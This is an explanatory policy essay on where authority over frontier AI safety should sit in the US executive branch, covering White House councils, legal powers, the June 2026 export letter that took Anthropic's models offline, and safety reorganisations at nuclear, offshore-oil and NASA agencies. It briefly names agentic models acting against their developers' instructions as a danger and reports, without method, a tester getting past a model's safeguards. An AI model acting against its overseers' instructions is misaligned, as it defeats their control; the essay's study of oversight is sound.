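# Where AI safety authority should sit in the US executive branch

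## How the White House makes policy and what its offices can do

AI safety authority is the power to make decisions about serious dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or to compel others to act on them. Several US departments and White House offices hold parts of this authority, and no statute gives all of it to any one of them. Deciding where it should sit means assigning four jobs: testing frontier models (AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached), receiving reports when something goes wrong, settling disputes between departments, and restricting releases that look dangerous. A president can give these jobs to existing bodies or set up a new one. President Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026.

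Most of the concern about AI safety comes from three dangers. A model that finds software flaws quickly can help an attacker break into a hospital or a power grid before anyone repairs them. A model with expert knowledge of biology can help someone with little training make a dangerous pathogen. And a model that works as an agent, running code and using accounts for hours without supervision, can act against the instructions of the people who built or deployed it. The Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies handle computer defence, the Department of Health and Human Services handles outbreaks, and no department has a long-standing duty to watch for software that acts against instructions. Any arrangement has to bring together officials who answer to different bosses, and most of the offices and procedures for doing that are in the White House.

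### Departments, the Executive Office and the White House staff

Nearly everyone in the executive branch works for a department or agency. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, counts about 2.01 million civilian staff at 22 large agencies in January 2026. The Department of Defense had 695,248, Homeland Security 229,342, Commerce 41,606 and Energy 12,431. All 22 agencies had shrunk over the previous year. Commerce lost about 15% of its staff and Energy 29%, which could make it harder to find AI testers there.

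The Executive Office of the President (EOP), the group of offices that serve the president directly, is comparatively small. Tevi Troy, a presidential historian who worked in George W. Bush's White House, puts its staff at about 1,800 people in *How Presidents Use White House Policy Councils to Manage Administration Priorities* (2024). He says most are career officials in places such as the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the federal budget.

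The White House staff is a smaller group within the EOP. It had 411 members on July 1, 2026, including 46 on loan from other agencies, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump White House has 411 employees, according to annual report* (2026). Most White House staff are political appointees, whom the president can dismiss at will. Political appointees are scarce elsewhere in the government. Troy estimates that a president gets about 4,000 in total, and typically fewer than a hundred in a department with tens of thousands of employees.

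Budget head counts for the specialist offices may leave out staff on loan from other departments. The White House's *Executive Office of the President* (2026), a chapter of the president's budget request, estimates 2026 staff at 55 for the National Security Council, 55 for the National Cyber Director and 33 for the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Yet Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the security council had 350 staff in May 2025, when the administration planned to cut about half of them. Loans probably explain much of the gap, since a department usually goes on paying the people it lends. Near the end of the Obama administration, the White House (2017) said almost 90% of the council's staff were career professionals, generally on one- or two-year loans from more than 30 departments and agencies. A White House office can therefore grow quickly by borrowing staff and shrink quickly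 when the loans end.

Seven offices come up repeatedly in arguments over AI.

| Office | What it does | Where it sits | Who created it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Council (NSC) | Advises the president on national security and coordinates the departments concerned | EOP | Congress, 1947 |
| National Economic Council (NEC) | Coordinates economic policy and advises the president on it | White House staff | President Clinton, by executive order, 1993 |
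| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Advises the president on science and technology and helps review research budgets | EOP | Congress, 1976 |
| National Cyber Director | Advises the president on cybersecurity and leads work on national cyber strategy | EOP | Congress, 2021 |
| Director of National Intelligence | Heads the intelligence agencies as a group and advises the president on intelligence | Separate office outside the EOP | Congress, 2004 |
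| National Security Agency | Intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems | Department of Defense | President Truman, by secret memorandum, 1952 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests AI models and works with their developers on standards | Department of Commerce | Commerce Department, 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute |

### Coordinating and operating

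The NSC and NEC are White House policy councils that gather departments' views, try to settle their disputes and prepare decisions for the president. They are also coordinating bodies, which convene and advise but do not carry out programmes or issue binding rules. A White House veteran told Troy that the whole operation exists to prepare the president for events and to prepare questions for him to decide. The departments carry out his decisions.

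Departments can do that work because they have operating authority, the legal power to run programmes, spend money or bind companies. If the government wants to keep a model out of foreign hands, the NSC can call a meeting about it but cannot order the developer to do anything. The Commerce Department can restrict the export because it has a statute for that purpose from Congress and licensing officers to apply it. OSTP is also too small to run a serious testing laboratory, with a budget of about $8 million for 2026.

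Officials have long been tempted to cross the line between coordinating policy and carrying it out. Truman complained that some early members of the NSC wanted to turn it into "an operating super-cabinet on the British model", and in the 1980s members of its staff ran secret arms sales to Iran. Some EOP offices also have duties beyond coordination. The US Trade Representative negotiates with other countries and enforces trade law. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a unit of the budget office, reviews 500 to 700 federal rules a year and in some administrations acts as what Troy calls a "gatekeeper". An office close to the president can therefore hold real power over what departments do, provided that a law or standing order gives it a specific decision to make.

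### Statutes and executive orders

A body's legal origin affects how long it lasts and what it can do. Congress creates a statutory body by passing a law, and only another law can abolish it. A president can also create a body by executive order, a written direction to the executive branch, which a successor can cancel without Congress. President Biden created a Gender Policy Council this way in 2021. Troy predicted in June 2024 that the next Republican president would probably disband it, and President Trump did so on his first day back in office. The NEC was also created by executive order, but it has survived since 1993 because every president has found it useful.

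An executive order also cannot create a new legal duty for a private company, though it can tell officials how to use the powers they already have. If no statute lets the government stop an AI developer from releasing a model, a president cannot create that power by founding a council.

A statute gives a White House office only limited protection. The 1947 act guarantees that the NSC exists and names its core members, but it sets no minimum staff size and cannot make a president listen. The regulatory review office rests on both a 1980 statute and several executive orders, yet it has shrunk from about 90 staff under President Reagan to about 55. Statutory offices also tend to have less privacy, because Congress often requires Senate confirmation for their heads, who can then expect to testify. The national security adviser, who runs the NSC staff, needs no Senate approval, and the public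 cannot request White House files under the Freedom of Information Act, as the Institute for Global Affairs' *Who's Who on Trump's National Security Council?* points out. Presidents value that privacy, but it is a weakness in an office that might have to explain publicly why it held back a company's product.

### One dispute, four levels

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in three weeks. Testers at CAISI find that the model can break into the control software of water plants with little human help. The company replies that its safeguards block such requests. Commerce officials would allow the release with those safeguards. Homeland Security officials want a delay until the water utilities fix the flaws. Defense officials want to start using the model themselves.

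The interagency process is the series of meetings through which departments settle questions they share. *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a White House memorandum that President Trump signed on January 20, 2025, sets the formal rules for this process under his administration.

The case starts in a policy coordination committee. A member of the NSC staff chairs it, and departments mostly send assistant secretaries, who rank two or three levels below the cabinet. The committee establishes what the tests showed and lists the options: release now, release first to vetted users, or wait. If everyone agrees, the matter can end there.

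If they disagree, the case goes to the Deputies Committee, where the departments' second-ranking officials meet under the principal deputy national security adviser. The deputies check that the analysis is sound and the options are real, and they can decide the question themselves where appropriate.

The Principals Committee comes next, made up of the cabinet secretaries without the president. The national security adviser chairs it under the 2025 memorandum, though Troy, describing White House practice in general, says the chief of staff does. The principals can act only by consensus, meaning every voting member present either backs the same option or formally abstains. If they don't reach consensus, one member's formal objection is enough to send the case to the full NSC. The principals also vote separately on whether the issue needs the president's attention, and again one dissenter can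 send it up.

The president chairs the full council and makes the decision. He may decide in a meeting or from a decision memo, a short paper that sets out the issue, the arguments and the options. Cecilia Muñoz, who directed domestic policy for President Obama, recalled in Statecraft's *How to Present Decisions to POTUS* that he took 20 or 30 such memos upstairs each evening and that meetings almost never ran over an hour. The decision then goes back to the department with the legal power to carry it out.

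If the White House saw the model mainly as an economic matter, it could send the dispute through the NEC instead. The dispute would go through much the same levels, but the procedure would be looser. Muñoz remembered the NSC circulating a written record of the agreements reached at each meeting so that departments could confirm it. The domestic and economic councils mostly didn't circulate such records, partly because they lacked the staff.

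### What the convening office controls

The office that runs this process has no formal authority to make decisions, but it can change the result by setting the agenda, choosing who attends the meetings and controlling the documents they discuss.

Any voting member may propose an agenda item, but under the White House memorandum the chair decides whether to include it. That choice matters because presidential attention is scarce. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How National Security Decisions are Made* (2016) quotes Ben Heineman's estimate that a president can have only five to ten top priorities on which he makes virtually all the decisions, and perhaps 25 more for which he sets a general direction. A warning about one model has to compete for a place among them. Muñoz found that officials who disliked where a decision was heading would also delay it by asking for more information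 or sending it slowly. In the water-plant case, a three-week delay would settle the matter, because the company would have released the model by then.

The 2025 rules affect AI most directly by setting who attends meetings. The secretaries of state, the treasury, defense, energy and the interior are members of the NSC, as is the attorney general. The secretary of commerce, whose department houses CAISI, is not. The secretary of homeland security is a member only when the council meets as the Homeland Security Council. The list of regular deputies has the same gaps and also omits the National Cyber Director and the head of OSTP. Two of the three departments in the example might therefore need an invitation from the chair, and an absent secretary cannot raise the objection that would send the case to the president. Cabinet members can still telephone the president, an option that the people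 who ran the tests don't have.

The official who drafts a memo can also influence the decision. In the Carter White House, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, drafted the papers that went between departments. Troy recounts that Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, had to come to the White House in person to change the wording, and rarely had time. In a memo on AI safety, a sentence such as "testers found a serious weakness, which the company has addressed" could be accurate and still determine the outcome. The process therefore depends on an honest broker, an official who presents every department's view fairly to the president and does not represent any one of them. Muñoz used that phrase for her own job. The 2025 memorandum also requires the NSC staff to convey officials' differences to the president "with accuracy and fidelity".

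Few disputes reach the president. Troy cites "one report from the Obama administration" for the figure that officials settled 95% of key national security decisions before they reached the principals. He credits Tom Donilon, then national security adviser, who pushed hard for early answers. Troy does not identify the report in either essay that uses the figure, which must depend heavily on what counted as a key decision. But an account of Donilon's tenure published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) also suggests that much was settled at lower levels, crediting him with more than 1,000 meetings of the Deputies Committee. If AI follows the pattern, deputies and assistant secretaries will settle most questions about which tests to run and what results should delay a release. Technical knowledge at those levels would then matter at least as much as direct access to the president.

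Recent practice has drifted from this formal system. By June 2025 the NSC had fewer than 50 policy experts, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio was also serving as acting national security adviser. Lawfare reported that the principals still met, but without regular coordination at lower levels. Under those conditions, the water-plant dispute could reach cabinet secretaries before anyone had worked through the options, and the official responsible for presenting every department's view fairly would also be running one of the departments.

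## Listing the jobs to be placed and the legal power each needs

The president's decision on the water-plant model is useful only if some official has the legal power to carry it out, and for some decisions no official does. AI safety authority includes six jobs: testing, handling incident reports, settling policy disputes, restricting releases, responding to crises, and setting rules for the government's own use of AI. These jobs need different legal powers, which Congress and successive presidents have spread across the executive branch.

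| Job | Legal power it needs | Who holds it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | None if the developer agrees; a statute to compel access | CAISI, the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, all with developers' consent |
| Receiving incident reports | None for voluntary reports; a statute to require them | The Super Intelligence Force, which has told companies to report; no general federal reporting law for AI exists |
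| Settling policy disputes | The president's authority over his subordinates | The NSC and NEC, and the Super Intelligence Force for AI |
| Restricting or delaying a release | A statute that binds developers | The Commerce Department, for exports only and on a disputed reading of the law |
| Responding to a crisis | Emergency statutes, which differ by type of harm | Homeland Security for civilian government networks, Health and Human Services for outbreaks, the Justice Department for crimes |
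| Setting rules for the government's own use of AI | The president's authority over departments, with statutes on purchasing and information security | The Office of Management and Budget for civilian agencies; a separate presidential memorandum covers national security agencies |

### What each job requires

A government tester needs no special legal power if the developer hands over the model. It needs only staff, secure computers and rules for protecting the developer's secrets. CAISI has such arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI. It cannot stop any of them from releasing a model, as the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers since April 2024. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, added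 classified tests of hacking ability, again with the developer's consent. Compulsory testing would need a statute that gave officials a right of access and penalized developers who refused it.

Any office can invite incident reports, but requiring them takes a law that defines an incident, sets a deadline and penalizes failure to report. Congress passed one for cyberattacks in 2022. The law told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks within 72 hours, and it let the agency subpoena those that don't. No federal law requires reports when an AI model acts against instructions. The Super Intelligence Force called such reports an obligation in October 2026, but Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, noted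 that the group's statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement.

The president needs no statute to settle a dispute between his subordinates. He can ask anyone he trusts to chair the meeting, so this is the easiest of the six jobs to give to an adviser. The Super Intelligence Force does some of this work for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its charter started a 120-day clock on October 15 (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

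Rules for the government's own use of AI also rest largely on the president's authority over departments. The Office of Management and Budget writes them for civilian agencies. National security agencies fall under NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum that the law firm Paul Weiss dates to June 5, 2026. The rules bind officials, but they can badly hurt a company. In February 2026, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time it had done that to an American company, according to R Street, a free-market think tank.

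In a crisis, officials' powers depend on what has gone wrong. The secretary of homeland security can order civilian agencies to protect or disconnect their own computers but cannot give that order to a private hospital. The secretary of health and human services can declare a public health emergency, and the FBI can investigate a break-in. None of these powers expressly lets an official make a company shut down a model running in its own data centre. To get the model shut down, officials would need the company's cooperation, a court order or an inventive reading of some other law.

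Restricting a release depends most heavily on statute, because the government is telling a private company that it may not offer its product.

### Why the president cannot just empower an adviser

Congress usually gives a power to a named official. This is the first obstacle for a president, who might reasonably want to give all six jobs to one capable White House adviser. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, for example, gives the secretary of commerce the power to control exports of sensitive technology. When Congress gives a power to the president himself, another statute lets him delegate it to the head of a department or agency, or to an official there whose post requires Senate confirmation. That statute does not cover White House advisers. Department heads can pass work to their own subordinates, but the federal appeals court in Washington held in U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC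 (2004) that an agency cannot hand its decisions to outsiders unless Congress has allowed it.

An adviser can still press the secretary to act. Legal scholars disagree about how far the president can go. Elena Kagan, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Presidential Administration* (2001) that when a statute gives a decision to a cabinet secretary, courts should generally read it as letting the president direct the result. Peter Strauss replied in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* (2007) that the decision belongs to the official Congress named, and that the president can only supervise. The difference is fairly small in practice, because a president can dismiss a secretary who refuses. Either way, the secretary has to sign the order to the company, and a secretary who thinks it unlawful has some room to resist.

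An executive order cannot fill the gap. In 1952, during a war and with a strike threatened, President Truman tried to seize the country's steel mills by executive order, and the Supreme Court stopped him because no statute allowed it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. The statute gave the order some force, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Trump's June 2026 order invoked no such statute. If it had required licences for models, courts would have blocked it at once, according to an analysis in Just Security, an online publication on law and national security.

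The Constitution also limits who can use a power that Congress has created. The Supreme Court ruled in Buckley v. Valeo (1976) that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law must be an officer appointed as the Constitution requires. The president nominates senior officers and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the president alone, a department head or a court appoint lesser officers. In that case, leaders of Congress had chosen some members of the Federal Election Commission, and the Court held that a commission chosen that way could not enforce the law.

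A decision can be overturned years later because the official who made it was improperly appointed. In Lucia v. SEC (2018), the Supreme Court found that SEC staff had chosen an in-house judge whom the commission itself should have appointed, and it ordered a new hearing before someone else. An AI developer could use the same argument against a White House adviser who ordered it to hold back a model. Congress could avoid this problem by creating a post with the power to give such orders. The post need not require Senate confirmation if a confirmed official can review the holder's decisions.

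Congress also controls the money. Borrowed staff can get a White House office started, but a 1944 law generally bars an agency more than a year old from running on other agencies' funds without Congress's approval. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) makes the June 2026 order "subject to the availability of appropriations". That wording is standard, but it matters more here than in most orders because testing models requires expensive computing and scarce specialists.

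### Power and secrecy

An office that gains real power loses much of its privacy. The Freedom of Information Act applies to agencies but not to the president's closest advisers, so courts have had to decide which White House offices count as agencies. Three decisions by the federal appeals court in Washington set most of the rules.

In Soucie v. David (1971), two citizens sought a report on the supersonic airliner that the government was helping to develop. The Office of Science and Technology, the predecessor of OSTP, refused, arguing that it was part of the president's staff. The court ruled that the office was an agency because it not only advised the president but also independently evaluated federal research programmes, which gave it "substantial independent authority in the exercise of specific functions". Congress accepted this distinction between advising the president and exercising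 independent authority when it amended the Freedom of Information Act in 1974.

Meyer v. Bush (1993) concerned President Reagan's Task Force on Regulatory Relief, which Vice President George H. W. Bush chaired. The task force, made up mostly of cabinet secretaries, helped settle disputes over proposed regulations. The court asked how closely the group worked with the president, what he had delegated to it and whether it had a structure of its own. With one judge dissenting, the court found that the task force was not an agency, even though its views carried great weight with the departments.

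The third case, Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President (1996), grew out of an attempt to stop the Reagan White House from erasing electronic messages. The court agreed that the NSC had a well-organised staff, but it ruled that the council was not an agency because the president chairs it and it had no substantial authority of its own. The NSC had answered some public requests for records for years, but the court did not think this settled the matter. The public can start asking for most NSC records only five years after a president leaves office, and that president can keep some categories closed for up to twelve.

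Under these cases, an office that only advises the president on dangerous AI models can keep its papers private. If the office can also stop a release on its own authority, a court would probably call it an agency. Companies, journalists and rivals could then request its files, and could probably challenge its decisions in court under the usual rules for agencies. The Freedom of Information Act exempts classified information, trade secrets and internal advice, so the agency could withhold instructions for getting round a model's safeguards, but it would find it much harder to withhold its general criteria for stopping a release.

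Officials can't count on an office's name or its place in the White House to keep their records from disclosure. In March 2025, a federal judge found that the US DOGE Service, the cost-cutting unit in the EOP, was probably an agency because of the power it seemed to exercise over other departments. The Supreme Court later narrowed the evidence that the challengers could demand in that case. The Super Intelligence Force looks more like the task force in Meyer, since its leaders hold other government jobs. But one of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build the system for incident reports, according to Stan. Reports that his Pentagon office receives would probably be agency records even if a court found that the task force was not an agency.

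Senate confirmation involves a similar trade-off. Senators routinely ask nominees to promise that they will testify, and the committees that question them also influence their offices' budgets and powers. By contrast, the Justice Department has argued since the 1970s that Congress cannot compel the president's closest advisers to testify. District judges rejected that claim in 2008 and 2019, but the Supreme Court has never settled it, and a determined White House can usually delay an appearance for months or years. If such an adviser in effect decides whether a company may release a model, Congress may be able to question only the secretary who signed the order. But confirmation could leave a new post empty for months, and models now change faster than that.

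### How Commerce forced two models offline in June 2026

The Commerce Department had only a minor part in the new testing arrangements, but it has made the most forceful use so far of federal power over a frontier model. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, a more powerful model that it kept to selected users because of its hacking ability. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter did not restrict Americans, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

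The two sides disagreed about the danger, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and that the result worked as a cyber weapon. News reports named the partner as Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Sacks said Anthropic refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor flaws, that the government already knew of them, and that other public models could find them too. The company also told AP that the letter did not specify the government's security concerns (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

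Commerce relied on the 2018 export control act, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One provision lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A regulation under the act also lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach foreign military intelligence. Officials call this an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. Commerce had often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

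Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, signed the letter, so the decision was legally his. Trump's order ten days earlier had given his department only a consulting role in the new tests and had let the director of the National Security Agency choose which models to cover. But Lutnick had at least an arguable statutory power to stop Anthropic, and the agency had none. It is less clear who decided in practice. Sacks describes "the administration" dealing with Anthropic before the letter went out, which suggests that the White House took part, but Sacks had already left his post there.

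The legal basis was weak in places. The military intelligence regulation applies only to certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered citizens of every foreign country. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Mayer Brown found those opinions still on the department's website.

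The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the same point about how a model works. Fable's users see its answers but never its weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. Commerce might reply that a rival can extract some of the technology by training its own model on those answers, a practice called distillation. The essay counters that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and that the export rules still do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

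Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal theory plausible. He suggests that some answers, such as working instructions for an attack, might themselves count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it could justify closing the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not stop them, which was in dispute. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that many members thought Commerce lacked this power, although Congress does sometimes pass laws to confirm powers that already exist.

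A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Three days later Lutnick let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again, and on June 30 Commerce lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access on July 1. Lifting the controls so quickly probably left the court with little to decide, so the next company to receive such a letter may face the same open questions.

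### Licensing without a licensing law

Under a licensing system, a company must get permission before it sells a product. Trump's June order expressly did not create one for AI, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Conner leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that published his fuller argument, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the sequence does. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It waited for approval before launching the model broadly in July. The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing new models in early August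 but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or what a developer must do to pass.

Conner's politics may influence his view of the administration, but R Street, which usually opposes regulation, also described the Anthropic letter as the compulsory approval that the order had ruled out. The evidence is still thin, because OpenAI agreed to its delay, and one letter that lasted less than three weeks does not prove that a company that refused a request would receive a similar letter. But Conner convincingly shows that developers now have good reason to act as if they needed permission.

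The government's control also depends partly on developers being unable to tell which users are foreign. Export controls stopped Americans from using Fable only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. A developer that checked its users' citizenship or residence could comply with the same letter and keep selling at home, even if the danger came from a criminal in the United States. The statute covers access by foreigners, but two of the three dangers, hacking and biological weapons, can come from anyone with access, and the third, a model that acts against instructions, does not require a malicious user.

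A licensing law would normally include published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a route of appeal, all of which the June letter lacked. Anthropic told AP that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026, so an official who wanted to stop a release over the developer's objections would probably have to start with another export-control letter.

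## How placement affects the weight given to safety

The secretary of commerce can send such a letter, but he may be reluctant to because he also answers for the success of American technology companies. He may also hear of a danger only after several layers of subordinates have decided that it deserves his time. An office's place in the government affects five things that can serve as tests for comparing placements: who hears its warnings, what else its leaders have to achieve, whether its staff can judge the evidence, what it can compel others to do, and how easily a later president can close it.

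| Test | Question | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the president | Can the head of the office put a warning before the president, in his own words, before the release date? | Find the written rule that gives him this right, name everyone who can block or edit the warning, and time a past case |
| Mission conflict | Does anyone who can overrule the office also answer for the sale, speed or use of the technology? | Read the duties and targets of each official up the chain, and find out who pays the safety staff |
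| Expertise | Can the office's own staff find an error in a developer's safety claim? | Count the people who could rerun the tests, leave out those on short loans, and check that they have the computers and the access |
| Legal powers | What can the office do if a company or another department refuses? | Cite the statute for each job and name the official who must sign |
| Durability | What would it take to close the office or remove its work? | Establish whether a law, an order or a memo created it, and who controls its budget and staff |

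An office doesn't need to pass all five tests. A testing laboratory can do without the power to stop a release if an official who has that power must read its results. The tests also conflict, because the protections that help an office survive a hostile president tend to distance it from every president.

### Why agencies neglect work that is hard to measure

Mission conflict can distort an agency's work even when everyone in it is honest and wants to do well. In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), Berkeley law professor Eric Biber explains why, using an economic theory about what happens when one party gives another several tasks. He argues that an agency will do too little of a task if its results are hard for outsiders to measure and it interferes with tasks they can measure easily.

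Suppose one office promotes exports of AI models and also screens the models for danger. Congress, which sets the office's budget, can see export sales in the quarterly trade figures but cannot see the attacks that screening prevented. Screening also delays sales. Because Congress rewards the results it can see, the head of the office moves staff from screening to exports. This can happen even if industry has not captured the office and the office shares Congress's wish for safety, as long as Congress cannot be sure of that and has to judge by results. The conflict would shrink if screening helped sales, for example because foreign buyers insisted on a safety certificate.

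Biber supports the theory with a history of the US Forest Service, which observers have accused of putting timber production ahead of conservation. This history covers only one agency, and economists developed the underlying models for private firms, where an employer can adjust pay to performance. Congress has cruder tools, such as budget cuts and unpleasant hearings. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting which task will suffer than how much it will suffer.

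It also suggests several remedies, all with drawbacks. Congress can make the difficult decisions itself, but it delegated them to save time. It can order an agency to find better measures of the neglected task, but the agency's staff may resist. It can give the tasks to separate agencies, though Biber warns that this is often impractical because the tasks involve the same decisions. For example, the decision to release an AI model determines both when the company can start selling it and who can misuse it. Congress can also let a second agency comment on the first one's decisions or block them.

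### Nuclear power, offshore oil and the space shuttle

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage a commercial nuclear industry and to protect the public from its hazards. The AEC separated its regulatory staff from its development staff in 1961, but both still answered to the same commissioners. The development side also controlled most of the money for safety research, and its leaders cared more about a new type of reactor than about testing the existing ones. In 1970 and 1971, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating core. At the hearings that followed, which produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, some of the government's experts testified that they doubted the AEC's rule on emergency cooling.

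Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in October 1974. The regulators became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in January 1975, and the research and weapons work went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration. But the AEC's priorities had started to change earlier. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told the industry that year that the commission would be a referee and no longer a promoter. In December 1973 the AEC tightened the disputed rule by lowering the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Safety was also only one reason for the split. After the oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon wanted an agency that could license reactors faster.

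On March 28, 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a stuck valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to a partial meltdown. The same kind of valve had stuck at an Ohio plant in September 1977, and the operators there had made a similar mistake, but neither the NRC nor the manufacturer clearly warned the Pennsylvania crew. A presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the NRC was preoccupied with licensing plants and still influenced by some of the AEC's promotional outlook. That isn't very surprising, since the AEC's regulatory staff had moved to the NRC as a group. No US power reactor melted down in the next four decades, but the overhaul of operator training and inspections by the NRC and the industry after the accident probably did more for safety than splitting up the AEC did.

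The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the royalties and enforced the safety rules. By the late 2000s it brought in roughly $13 billion a year, while about 55 inspectors covered some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in US history. The national commission that investigated the disaster reported in January 2011 that the pursuit of revenue had long outweighed safety at the service. The commission also found that the service's budget and technical skills had not kept up as companies drilled in deeper water, so more and better-trained inspectors might have helped even without a reorganisation.

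Within a month of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would split up the bureau that handled leasing, safety and royalties. An office for royalties opened in October 2010, and separate bureaus for leasing and safety followed in October 2011. Interior had issued its main new rules on drilling and safety management a year earlier, while one bureau still handled both leasing and safety. In 2016 Congress's auditors found that the new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement, and that it still relied on some policies from before the spill. The bureau's rules also still changed with the administration. The Obama administration tightened the rules on controlling wells in 2016, and the Trump administration loosened them in 2019. No spill of comparable size occurred in US waters over the next decade, but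 none had occurred before Deepwater Horizon either.

NASA had difficulty with safety staff who worked inside an operating programme. On January 16, 2003, a piece of foam from the fuel tank hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers turned the requests down or let them drop. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. In August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that safety staff had attended the key meetings but stayed passive. The shuttle programme paid for much of their work, and its managers were under pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004.

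NASA had already set up a separate safety office at headquarters after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, and its head reported to NASA's administrator. But the board found that this office had no direct authority over the safety staff in the shuttle programme and too little money of its own. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the safety requirements and decide on every exception to them. Headquarters would pay for this authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

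NASA then strengthened both its safety office and its technical authority, and their first hard test came in 2006. The chief engineer and the chief safety officer recorded their opposition to launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come off the tank again. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight went safely. Under the new arrangement, the objection reached the top of the agency in writing, which hadn't happened in 2003, but the two officers had no power to veto the launch.

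The shuttle flew 22 more missions after the Columbia accident without a death, but this is weak evidence that the changes worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate, 22 flights in a row would be safe about two times in three even if nothing had changed.

### Did the reorganisations make the difference?

In all three cases, a government that cared enough about safety to reorganise also wrote stricter rules, hired inspectors and focused on safety for a few years. Any of these could explain a better record. The cases also come from disasters and public rows, so they leave out agencies that managed two missions well and therefore never had a commission investigate them.

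The Federal Aviation Administration may be such an agency. Biber includes it among his examples of conflicting goals because the law requires it to encourage civil aviation as well as keep it safe. Yet travel on US airlines became far safer over the decades in which the agency did both. Biber's theory can account for this, because crashes are easy to count and people who are afraid of crashing don't buy tickets, so safety and growth partly support each other.

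Promotion and safety support each other less in AI than in aviation, at least for the most serious dangers. A company whose chatbot keeps giving wrong answers will lose customers, as an unsafe airline does, but one whose model helps a stranger hack a water plant may lose very few, because the victims are mostly not its customers. An office that promotes AI would therefore have a fairly good reason of its own to care about reliability, but a much weaker one to care about hacking or biological weapons.

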